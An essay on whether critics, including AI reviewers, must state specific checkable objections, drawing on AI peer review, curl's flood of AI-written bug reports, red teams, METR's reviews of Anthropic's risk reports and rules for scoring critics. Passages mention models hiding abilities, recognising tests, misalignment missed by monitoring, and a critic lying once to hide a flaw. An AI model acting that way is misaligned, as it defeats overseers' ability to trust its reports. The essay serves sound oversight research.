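The AAAI pilot can't show how serious the problem is, because authors did not have to answer the AI reviews point by point. Their favourable ratings may partly reflect this. The ICLR trial gives a small hint, since authors' rebuttals were 48 words longer, on average, when the tool had selected the reviewer for feedback. Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer rebuttals as a sign of engagement, which they may be, but they are also more work for authors to write.

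According to Li, no study has yet examined how AI reviews affect a normal review cycle, in which authors must reply. He also admits that authors may favour whichever review asks less of them. So small objections could plausibly crowd out large ones, but nobody has measured whether they do. An experimenter could test this by giving editors the same serious objection, either alone or among 29 true minor ones, along with the authors' replies, and comparing the editors' decisions.

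A conference could instead ask an AI reviewer for only its three most important points, which would immediately reduce the burden. But this works only if the reviewer can tell which points are important, and in the AAAI survey and the tests on mathematics papers, AI reviewers have done worst at judging importance.

### Vague objections from biased or hurried people

AI systems fail to match human reviews, but those reviews are not a very high standard. Defenders of the specificity rule can reply that many vague human objections come from bias or haste, and that a judge loses little by ignoring them.

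Plenty of evidence shows that human reviewing is unreliable. Thakkar and colleagues note that when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two independent committees in 2014, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. King and Worthington list research on biases for and against particular authors, topics and methods, and on resistance to findings that depart from accepted views. A reviewer who dislikes a paper for one of these reasons may well write only that it is "not convincing".

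Hasty reading also weakens peer reviews. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) had experts mark the deficient parts of human reviews. A major cause of the deficiencies was that the reviewer had misunderstood the paper or raised a concern that its text already answered. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research by AI agents, describes an experiment in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal read a manuscript with eight deliberately inserted weaknesses. The reviewers found two on average, and 16% found none.

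These findings show that human reviewers miss a lot and often object without good grounds. They don't show that vague objections are wrong more often than specific ones, and the reply depends on that claim. For example, a reviewer who overlooks a table and asks for its results has made a specific but false objection. To test the reply, someone would have to thoroughly investigate papers that received vague comments in real reviews and find out how often the comments reflected a serious problem.

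The ICLR trial offers a little evidence about haste. Reviewers who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to update their reviews than those who submitted close to it or late. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that the early reviewers were better organised and more engaged. But some of the late reviewers may have had reasons for their vague comments and no time to write them down. A judge who discarded those comments would lose the reasons too.

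Reducing bias is an even weaker argument for the rule, because a biased reviewer can easily be specific. The counterexample search found at least a small fault in 64% of the earlier mathematics papers. A reviewer who wants to reject a paper for bad reasons can now run it through an AI system and choose from a list of true objections that the chair can confirm.

Some AI reviewers will list flaws in almost any paper. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) asked four models to review 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Depending on the model, the share of articles recommended for major revision or rejection ranged from 17.5% to 100%. When Hamroun planted a serious flaw in each article, the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws. Some of the harsh recommendations may have been fair, since published articles do contain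 faults, but a recommendation that never varies can't help an editor choose between papers.

Asking for specifics exposes some prejudice. If a reviewer calls a method unsuitable and can't name anything it gets wrong, the chair has reason to give the comment less weight. But a reviewer with a sound doubt about a paper's importance may also be unable to name a specific flaw. Human reviewers seem to add most when they assess a paper's core idea, novelty and significance, which are also the hardest things to criticize by naming a flaw the chair can confirm.

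A good reviewer can still make "This isn't important" more useful by naming a cheaper method that already solves the same problem well enough. The chair can confirm that the cheaper method exists and read how well it performs. Two experts who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether the remaining improvement deserves a place at the conference.

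## What security reports and red teams show

A software security report counts when someone else can reproduce the fault, which is a clearer test than reviewers of papers face. The reporter tells the maintainers (the people who look after the software) which version and settings to use, and usually attaches a reproducer, a small file or script that triggers the failure. The maintainers run it to see whether the failure occurs. This is the strictest form of the specificity rule, because the critic must also supply a way to check the objection.

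Maintainers have good reasons to be strict. Anyone can send them a report under an invented name, and some senders are after money or credit. Many maintainers are volunteers, and when they confirm a vulnerability, they have to fix it, publish a notice and sometimes release a new version early. A reproducer works equally well whoever wrote it, so maintainers don't have to decide whether to trust the sender.

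Reproducing a reported failure proves that this version of the program, with these settings and this input, fails as the reporter described. It doesn't prove that the reporter has understood the cause, that an attacker could supply the input, or that the failure would harm anyone. For example, a program may crash when its owner gives it a garbled settings file, but someone who can already edit the owner's settings may gain nothing from the crash. To call it a vulnerability, the maintainers have to decide what the program should protect, and from whom. A failed attempt to reproduce a fault proves even less, because some faults appear only on certain machines or depend on timing.

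### When reports became cheap

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) and many other posts what happened when AI made vulnerability reports cheap to write.

For years the project paid rewards, called bug bounties, for confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg told The Stack that the scheme had turned up about 87 of them and paid out over $100,000. Then people began to send in whatever a chatbot gave them. A summary of Stenberg's talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* lists invented vulnerabilities, made-up function names and false alarms about strcpy, a common function for copying text. These reports looked specific, but they were long and elaborate, and a maintainer had to work through each one to find out that it was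 wrong. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that only about 5% of that year's reports had described a real vulnerability.

Requiring a working reproducer would have exposed most of the invented flaws, since nobody can trigger a fault in a function that doesn't exist. Stenberg first tried to change how reporters behaved. According to LWN, he added a form that asked whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Reporters he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reports that seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026 and that curl ended the bounty at the end of that month. In its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find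 and make up" problems.

Refusing all AI-written reports would have been a mistake even then. Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

Within three months, in April, Stenberg (2026) announced in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk reports had stopped. A summary of the post, daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, adds that the volume of reports had doubled again and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to about 15% or 16%. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who only wanted money. But a poll found the same trend at dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django, so better models probably explain much of the improvement.

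Good reports turned out to be harder for curl's maintainers to handle than bad ones. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a passage by Stenberg quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). The maintainers took no vulnerability reports in July and felt the relief within days. In October, Stenberg brought a release forward by a few weeks because one report had revealed a serious flaw, the first that curl had rated "high" since 2023 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). AI probably helped find it, since Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months involved AI to some extent.

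AI systems now write good reproducers too. Writing one used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work, but according to Stenberg it now takes "a prompt or two". The maintainers therefore spend less effort checking whether a fault exists and more deciding whether it matters.

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source software for security faults, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last report got the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner's precision was therefore 91% (41 of 45) if any real problem counts, but only 11% if only vulnerabilities count. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so the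 11% slightly understates the scanner's performance.

Many recent reports describe what Stenberg calls "crazy combos", sequences of options that make curl misbehave but that nobody is likely to use. Each report is specific, and anyone can reproduce the flaw. curl's options can be combined in so many ways that a tireless critic could keep raising true objections almost indefinitely. Stenberg has considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but the public catalogue of vulnerabilities has an appeals process, and someone else would list the flaws if the curl project refused.

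Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report faults of low or medium severity on its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More serious faults stay private. The new rule lets more people judge reports without changing the standard of proof. It also lets attackers read about the less serious faults before a fix is ready, a risk Stenberg accepts in order to share the work.

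### A contest that paid for proof

Software can also confirm reported flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it this way in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source programs without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. To score for finding one, a system had to submit a "proof of vulnerability", an input that made the program fail when the organisers ran it. Monitoring tools detected the failure, so no expert had to read an argument that the flaw was real.

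According to DARPA's results, the seven finalists together found 54 of the 70 planted vulnerabilities (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). At the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and repaired 25%. The finalists also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average.

This is strong evidence that a critic can meet a very strict standard and still find many flaws, at least when computing is cheap and the critic can keep trying until something breaks. Today's models would presumably do better. But the organisers planted only flaws that an input could trigger, much as OpenAI's contractors planted only bugs that they could describe in a comment. Flaws that no input could trigger earned no points and weren't counted in the 23% that the systems missed.

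### Faults with nothing to run

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, gives an example of such a fault in its list of the most serious risks to web applications. A cinema chain lets groups of up to fifteen people book without paying a deposit, so somebody could make enough of these bookings to fill every seat in every cinema. No program crashes, and every line of code may do what its author intended. More careful programming would not fix the fault because it is in the booking rule.

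A missing safeguard can also go unnoticed. If a hospital's software keeps no record of who changed a prescription, the gap causes no trouble until somebody needs to know. Other faults arise from combinations. Letting a clerk add new suppliers may be reasonable, as may letting a clerk approve payments, and each permission would pass an inspection by itself. But if a company gives both to the same clerk, nobody else is there to notice an invented supplier.

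Security engineers look for these faults by threat modelling, which they can do before anyone has written any code. They draw the parts of the system and the data that moves between them, and mark the points where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part. Then they go through the drawing and ask what could go wrong at each point. A checklist from Microsoft called STRIDE suggests six answers:

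- someone pretends to be someone else;
- someone alters data;
- someone denies having done something;
- someone reads what they shouldn't;
- someone makes the service unavailable;
- someone gains powers they shouldn't have.

For each threat, the team decides whether to remove, reduce or accept it. Design review works similarly, with experienced engineers questioning the plan as a whole.

A judge can check such an objection without a demonstration. If an engineer points out that nothing limits how many group bookings one person can make, the designer can look for a limit and find none. This is the same kind of check as looking for a missing control group. Judging how much the gap matters is harder, because the team has to guess who might exploit it and what they would gain.

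Threat modelling also misses many threats. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) had student teams apply STRIDE to a system design. About four in five of the threats the teams listed were valid, but they overlooked around two thirds of the threats the experts had identified. Experienced engineers would probably do better, but asking a list of questions about every part of a system doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of the right answers.

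### People appointed to object

A red team is a group that an organisation appoints to attack its own plan or system. Some red teams break into computers and have to meet much the same standard of proof as security researchers. Others criticise military plans or intelligence assessments, where they can't run anything to demonstrate a flaw.

The US intelligence community's handbook, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), tells an appointed devil's advocate to write down the main judgement and the assumptions behind it, and pick the assumptions that look easiest to challenge. The advocate then checks the evidence for weak sources, possible deception and gaps, and presents whatever supports a different conclusion. The handbook asks for definite objections, but the advocate doesn't have to show that the judgement is false and can object that a gap makes the evidence inadequate.

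A premortem requires much less at the start. Gary Klein describes the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before a project begins, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each until the leader has a full list. The leader then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

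At one large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest faded when the chief executive retired. Nobody could have proved this in advance, and anyone who raised it unprompted might have sounded disloyal. Once it was on the list, the company could check who else at the top would keep the project going.

The US Army's *Red Team Handbook* includes the premortem, along with ways to collect ideas anonymously so that junior members can disagree with their superiors.

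The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein says that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it, but the 1989 study he cites, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, didn't test whether people's explanations were correct. It compared the explanations they gave, and being sure of the outcome changed these more than looking back on it did. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than ordinary criticism did. That is useful if they were overconfident, but it doesn't show that they had found the plan's real weaknesses.

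In a premortem, everyone raises objections for a few minutes, while a devil's advocate is one person assigned to object. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared appointed advocates with people who sincerely disagreed with their group. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas. Another experiment by Nemeth and colleagues, published the same year, suggests one reason. People who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for their existing view, whereas those who heard sincere dissent considered both sides.

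An appointed critic may still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on a single expert's recommendation.

When a colleague who normally supports the team's plans says that a new one worries her, her objection is some evidence of a problem, even before she gives reasons. A devil's advocate would have opposed any plan, so only the content of the objection can be evidence. It is therefore fairer to demand specifics from an appointed critic than from a sincere dissenter. AI critics usually object because somebody has told them to, so they are in the devil's advocate's position unless they sometimes report finding no faults and have a record of being right when they do.

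### Outside review of a company's safety claims

AI companies have begun to publish arguments that their own systems are safe enough, and to ask outsiders to criticise them. Anthropic's first attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concluded that the risk of its models taking harmful actions on their own was very low but not negligible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report. Here METR is the critic, Anthropic is the author, and the judges include Anthropic's leadership, governments and the public.

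In a later report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but objected, unusually clearly, that the evidence was inadequate to establish it. Part of the case rested on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before fully automating it.

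The review also reports one localized flaw, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Anthropic could correct that in a minute, but the survey would still be too small. A judge who accepted only the miscount, the easiest objection to check, would have missed the ones that mattered most.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of information that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It expected Anthropic to revise the report in response, so an author can evidently act on an objection that the evidence is inadequate if the critic explains what is missing.

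Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August 2026, raised the estimated risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

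These two verdicts are consistent because Jurkovic and colleagues reached the same conclusion for different reasons. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. This disagreement becomes important as models improve. If limited ability is what keeps the risk low, each more capable model weakens the case that the risk is low, even if Anthropic's safeguards are as good as before.

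The objection is specific about the claim (that the models are not seriously misaligned), the evidence (Anthropic's tests and monitoring) and what the evidence leaves open (misalignment that those methods would miss). A judge who dismissed the objection unless METR could demonstrate a dangerously misaligned model would be asking for the kind of proof that NASA's managers wanted before the Challenger launch.

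Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic can check this part of the objection, but an outside reader can only ask whether METR is competent, was free to speak, and has been right before. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages from it, but did neither.

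Ignoring the objection because the public can't check it would give companies an incentive to protect weak arguments by withholding whatever a critic needs to expose them. The author of an obscure proof can similarly make objections harder to verify. Companies can have other reasons to withhold evidence, though. Anthropic says it redacted parts of a later assessment to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

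That assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows a partial remedy. METR had much greater access this time, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. However, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't examine the redacted evidence, but they know roughly where it was removed and how much the findings depend on it.

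Even METR's greater access didn't settle everything. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Two people with the same confidential documents may still reach different estimates, while a reproducer can show them both the same crash.

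### Writing the doubts down

Engineers use safety cases to keep such objections from getting lost. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that people can examine, such as a test result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) follows this pattern for misalignment, with eight numbered claims. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and another is that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could occur.

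A defeater is a reason why part of such an argument might fail. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), in *Eliminative Argumentation*, distinguish three kinds and illustrate their method with the claim that a lamp will light when someone presses its switch. The evidence is that an inspector has checked the bulb, the power and the connection to the switch.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
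|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The bulb has burnt out |
| Undermining | The evidence | The inspector's meter was faulty |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The lamp could fail in some way nobody checked |

An undercutting defeater is an adequacy objection. The bulb, the power and the connection may all be fine, and the inspector may have reported on them truthfully, but the conclusion doesn't follow if the light could fail in a fourth way. An engineer can mark this objection at a specific place on a diagram of the argument, the link between the evidence and the claim. METR's main complaint would go on the link between "our methods found no severe misalignment" and "there is probably none".

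Once a defeater is on the diagram, the engineers try to eliminate it by gathering evidence or changing the system. Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified, so a case that has eliminated three of four scores 3|4. The score records work done, not a 75% chance of safety, since the remaining defeater may be the only serious one. A team that identifies fewer defeaters will also find it easier to get a full score.

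Some doubts will remain however long the engineers work. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed an approach to safety cases called Assurance 2.0, call these residual doubts. The engineers must state each one, judge how much harm could follow if it proved justified, and either accept it openly or improve the case. An expert's unexplained suspicion could also be recorded in the case as a doubt that someone has to investigate, without counting as proof that the system is unsafe.

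Anthropic's report has a section on limitations that serves a similar purpose, and another with Claude's review of the assessment. The limitations include the possibility that models are better at hiding their abilities than Anthropic believes, that they recognise more often when they are being tested, and that some misalignment appears only in particular contexts and is harder to find than expected.

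Writing down a doubt doesn't reduce it, and accepting doubts one at a time can hide their combined effect. If models often recognise tests, Anthropic has weaker evidence about both their hidden abilities and misalignment that appears only outside tests. Each doubt might look tolerable if the rest of the case were sound. A reviewer who accepts each doubt separately makes the same mistake as the researcher who defends twelve small choices one by one.

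## Intermediate rules and what they cost

Engineers can record an unresolved doubt in a safety case, but somebody still has to decide how much it should affect the verdict. The strict specificity rule gives such a doubt no weight. Four milder rules give it some, and they differ in who bears the consequences when the doubt turns out to be groundless.

| Rule | What happens to a diffuse concern | Who pays for a false alarm | How a critic could abuse it |
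|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable flaws only | The judge ignores it | Nobody | List true nitpicks and look for nothing harder |
| Concerns trigger review | Someone examines the work more closely, and only a flaw found there counts | The reviewer | Voice a doubt about everything |
| Scored probability | The critic says how likely a flaw is, and the judge weighs that by the critic's record | The critic, whose score gets worse | Build a good record, then lie once |
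| Grounds or a test | It counts if the critic gives facts that support it, or a test that would settle it | The judge, who weighs the facts or runs the test | Recite grounds that would fit any work |
| Burden on the author | If the critic is credible, the author must supply more evidence | The author | Bury an author in requests |

A judge can combine these rules, for instance by using the critic's stated probabilities to choose which concerns go to review.

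### One concern in six

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 data analyses, of which 900 are sound, 30 have a diffuse flaw, and 70 have localized flaws. We can set aside the 70 because a critic can point to localized flaws under any of the rules. The critic voices a diffuse concern about 18 of the 30 analyses with diffuse flaws and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so one in six of its 108 concerns is right. None of the rules recovers the 12 diffuse flaws the critic didn't notice, unless someone also checks the work it passed.

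A judge who discards the concerns lets 18 flawed analyses through. A judge who blocks every analysis with a concern stops those 18 and also 90 sound ones. A two-hour review of all 108 takes 216 hours, and if it confirms 12 of the 18 flaws, each confirmed flaw costs 18 hours. In general,

hours per confirmed flaw = t / (p × c)

where t is the length of a review, p is the share of concerns that are right, and c is the share of real flaws that a review confirms. Without the critic, a judge would have to pick analyses at random, and only one in 31 has a diffuse flaw. Each confirmed flaw would then cost 93 hours. So concerns that are wrong five times out of six still save about four fifths of the work.

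Whether to use them depends on how many hours a missed flaw wastes. Suppose that blocking a sound analysis wastes ten hours and that reviewers never condemn sound work. If a missed flaw wastes L hours, discarding the concerns loses 18 × L hours, blocking loses 900, and review uses up 216 + 6 × L, because reviewers fail to confirm six of the flaws. When L is 10, the totals are 180 hours for discarding, 900 for blocking and 276 for review, so discarding loses the fewest hours. When L is 50, the totals are 900, 900 and 516, so review is best. When L is 1,000, they are 18,000, 900 and 6,216, so the judge should block all 108.

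These boundaries depend heavily on the critic's accuracy. In the table, the critic detects the same 18 flaws in each case but raises 18, 90 or 450 false alarms.

| Share of concerns that are right | Discard if a missed flaw costs | Review if it costs | Block if it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | under 6 hours | 6 to 18 hours | over 18 hours |
| 1 in 6 | under 18 hours | 18 to 114 hours | over 114 hours |
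| 1 in 26 | under 78 hours | 78 to 594 hours | over 594 hours |

If blocking a sound analysis wastes less than 3.6 hours, review is never the option with the smallest loss for the one-in-six critic. An AI system can often redo its work in minutes, so a judge with a vague doubt about an analysis might as well discard it and ask for another. But the same system may repeat the flaw, and the judge may keep asking until the critic happens to miss it.

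### Sending doubtful cases to people

The example assumes that reviewers confirm two thirds of the real flaws. Experiments on checking AI systems' verdicts suggest that this may be optimistic. In them, an AI system judges each case, and people take over when its confidence is low. Low confidence isn't the same as a critic's suspicion, but with either one, a reviewer learns that something may be wrong without learning what.

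The most encouraging result comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper in which an AI system checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The system rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the majority verdict of human raters replaced the system's. The human majority was right on 71.3% of those sentences and the system on 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it did well on these same sentences, so the reported gain is probably a little too high.

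Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the raters could see the search results and quotations the system had found. When they also saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the system too much. As the raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping.

A larger experiment found no such gain on average. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including signs of deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or the model would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the model alone. But across 260 combinations of datasets and confidence measures, routing by confidence was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources, even though Shi and colleagues picked the best routing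 policy for each combination after seeing the test results.

Reviewers also caught fewer of the model's errors when it helped them. Without help, groups of three people were right on 36.7% of the items that the model got wrong. When it showed them three possible answers with reasons, they were right on only 20.6%. Shi and colleagues say they didn't design the comparison to establish cause. However, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found something similar on 122 items where the model was unsure. The model's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where it was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance.

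If reviewers in the invented example confirmed only six of the 18 flaws, each confirmed flaw would take 36 hours instead of 18. A judge who wants reviewers to think for themselves could give them the work and the evidence, and withhold the critic's argument until they have reached a view. In these studies the model's answers led people to overlook errors, but a critic's argument could also lead them to see flaws in sound work.

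Routing by confidence also misses the errors a judge makes confidently, because those verdicts are never reviewed. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a system that accepts confident verdicts from a cheap AI judge and sends the rest to a stronger one. On prose with no reference answer, every AI judge tested was close to guessing but still confident. Such prose is also likely to contain diffuse flaws.

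A dishonest critic can easily abuse this rule, because a vague doubt takes one sentence to write and two hours to investigate. If the critic doubted all 930 analyses, reviewers would spend 1,860 hours on them. A lazy critic would waste as much time without meaning to. Limiting the number of concerns a critic can raise caps the hours reviewers spend and gives an honest critic a reason to save concerns for the worst cases.

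### Scoring the critic's probabilities

Another way to discourage careless doubts is to make the critic state the probability of a flaw each time and score those probabilities for accuracy. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if there is a flaw and 0 if there isn't, so lower is better. A critic who states a 90% chance of a flaw scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the analysis is flawed and 0.81 if it is sound.

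In the example, one concern in six is right. A critic who says so each time scores, on average,

1/6 × (1/6 − 1)² + 5/6 × (1/6)² ≈ 0.14

A critic who says 90% each time scores

1/6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 5/6 × 0.9² ≈ 0.68

Exaggeration therefore makes the score almost five times as bad. If the true probability is p and the critic reports q, the average score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so the critic gets the best average score by reporting honestly.

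The score also rewards a critic for distinguishing strong concerns from weak ones. Suppose the critic gives 18 of the analyses a 50% chance of being flawed and the other 90 a 10% chance. Nine in each group are flawed. The critic's average score improves from 0.14 to 0.12. More usefully, reviewing the first group takes six hours per confirmed flaw and reviewing the second takes 30, so a judge with little time can start with the first.

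The critic has to give a probability for every analysis, including those it has no complaint about. If only its concerns counted, it could get a perfect score of zero by never raising one. Even under this rule, a lazy critic can do nearly as well as a diligent one. Over all 930 analyses, a critic that says one in six for the 108 and gives the correct low figure for the rest scores 0.029. A critic that reads nothing and always gives the base rate of 3.2% scores 0.031. The fair baseline for a critic's score is therefore 0.031, not zero.

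Developers can build this penalty into training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method by Damani and colleagues at MIT, in which a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. This penalty can never exceed 1. Under a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, a model could sometimes score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating no confidence in it. That would earn 0, while a model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so would average −0.19. Under the Brier penalty, the same honest attempt would average 0.25.

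Without such training, AI systems tend to be overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) both report that AI judges state more confidence than their accuracy supports. *A-ProS* (2026) tested critics that gave hints to a model after it failed a programming problem. The critics' stated confidence differed from their hints' success rate by about 37 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, the best-calibrated critic, and by 50 for Codestral-2508. These figures may overstate the critics' miscalibration, because a good hint fails if the model receiving it can't use it.

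Correcting the numbers afterwards is of limited help. When Shi and colleagues rescaled the models' confidence to match their accuracy, the numbers became more accurate on average but didn't necessarily get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the example, a critic who says one in six about everything is right on average if one in six is the average, but that doesn't help anyone decide what to review first.

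*ExecuCritic* (2026) adjusts a critic's influence automatically. A model writes several programs for one task, and the method compares the critic's ranking of them with the test results. The more closely the two agree, the more the critic's scores affect training. If they are unrelated, the scores have no effect, and if the critic ranks the programs backwards, its scores count in reverse. This is a good defence against an unreliable or hostile critic when the tests are sound. But a critic that correctly ranks a program lower for a flaw the tests miss will disagree with the test results and lose influence.

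A probability also gives the judge little help in finding the flaw. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a network trained with a Brier penalty to estimate the probability that a model's solution would succeed, updated word by word. The estimate fell when a contradiction appeared in a mathematical solution, but not at the earlier step that caused it. A judge who looked for the error where the estimate fell would be looking too late in the solution.

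### Outcomes that nobody knows

Scoring a critic requires someone to find out whether each analysis was flawed. Weather forecasters know by the next evening whether it rained, but a diffuse flaw in an analysis may go unnoticed for years. If the judge discards vague concerns, nobody finds out whether they were right, and the critic never gets a track record.

Reviewers' verdicts give a critic outcomes to train on, but they are sometimes wrong. In the example, reviewers confirm only 12 of the 18 real flaws, so the critic appears to be right about 11% of its concerns when it is actually right about 17%. A critic trained on those verdicts will learn to report 11% confidence, because it learns to predict what reviewers will confirm. If reviewers are worst at confirming subtle flaws, the critic will understate its confidence most on those flaws.

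The judge also needs to know about the work that the critic passed. Of the 822 analyses in which the critic raised no concern, 12 are flawed. Reviewing a random 100 of them would take 200 hours and confirm about one flaw. That is a lot of time for one flaw, but without the review the judge can't tell a critic that misses most flaws from one that misses few.

Even honestly recorded outcomes accumulate slowly. With 108 resolved concerns, a critic who is right one time in six would usually show a success rate between 10% and 24%. If a missed flaw wastes 30 hours, that critic would look barely worth hearing at 10% and clearly worth hearing at 24%. Narrowing the range to two percentage points on either side would take about 1,300 concerns.

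Methods designed to guarantee a limit on errors also need cases with known outcomes. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) uses 500 labelled cases to decide when a weak AI judge should pass a case to a stronger one. When the judge's confidence was taken at face value, agreement with people fell short of the intended level on some datasets. In the invented example, 500 labelled analyses would include only about 16 with diffuse flaws, and the labellers might miss several of those.

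The most serious abuse takes only one lie. Suppose a critic gives honest probabilities for 1,000 analyses, then gives 0% for one more to hide a flaw. If someone later discovers the flaw, the lie adds at most 0.001 to the critic's average score, so its record would still look excellent. A good record is therefore good evidence that a critic isn't lazy or prone to exaggeration, but weak evidence that it won't lie in a case that matters.

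### Specific and articulable facts

In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court ruled that police officers need less evidence to stop someone and search them for weapons than to make an arrest, but that an officer "must be able to point to specific and articulable facts". The court refused to accept "inarticulate hunches". A similar rule for AI critics would require them to give grounds for an objection, or a test that would settle the matter, but not to locate the flaw.

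The case began with a hunch, according to the ruling on FindLaw. In October 1963, Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective with 35 years' experience, noticed two men on a street corner. He couldn't say what had drawn his eye, except that they "didn't look right". He watched for ten to twelve minutes while they took turns walking past the same shop, looking in the window and coming back to confer, about a dozen times in all. He suspected they were planning a robbery, stopped them and a third man, and found guns on two of the three.

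McFadden's hunch didn't justify the search, but it led him to watch until he had facts that did. An AI critic can likewise use more computing time to check work it distrusts before it raises an objection with the judge. This makes the rule less harsh than it sounds, because the critic can still use a suspicion to decide what to examine, even when that suspicion carries no weight with anyone else.

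No single fact has to be damning. The justices described what McFadden saw as a series of acts, "each of them perhaps innocent in itself", that together justified a closer look. Critics need the same allowance when a study makes twelve convenient choices. They can list the choices, show that all of them favour the conclusion, and propose rerunning the analysis with the alternatives.

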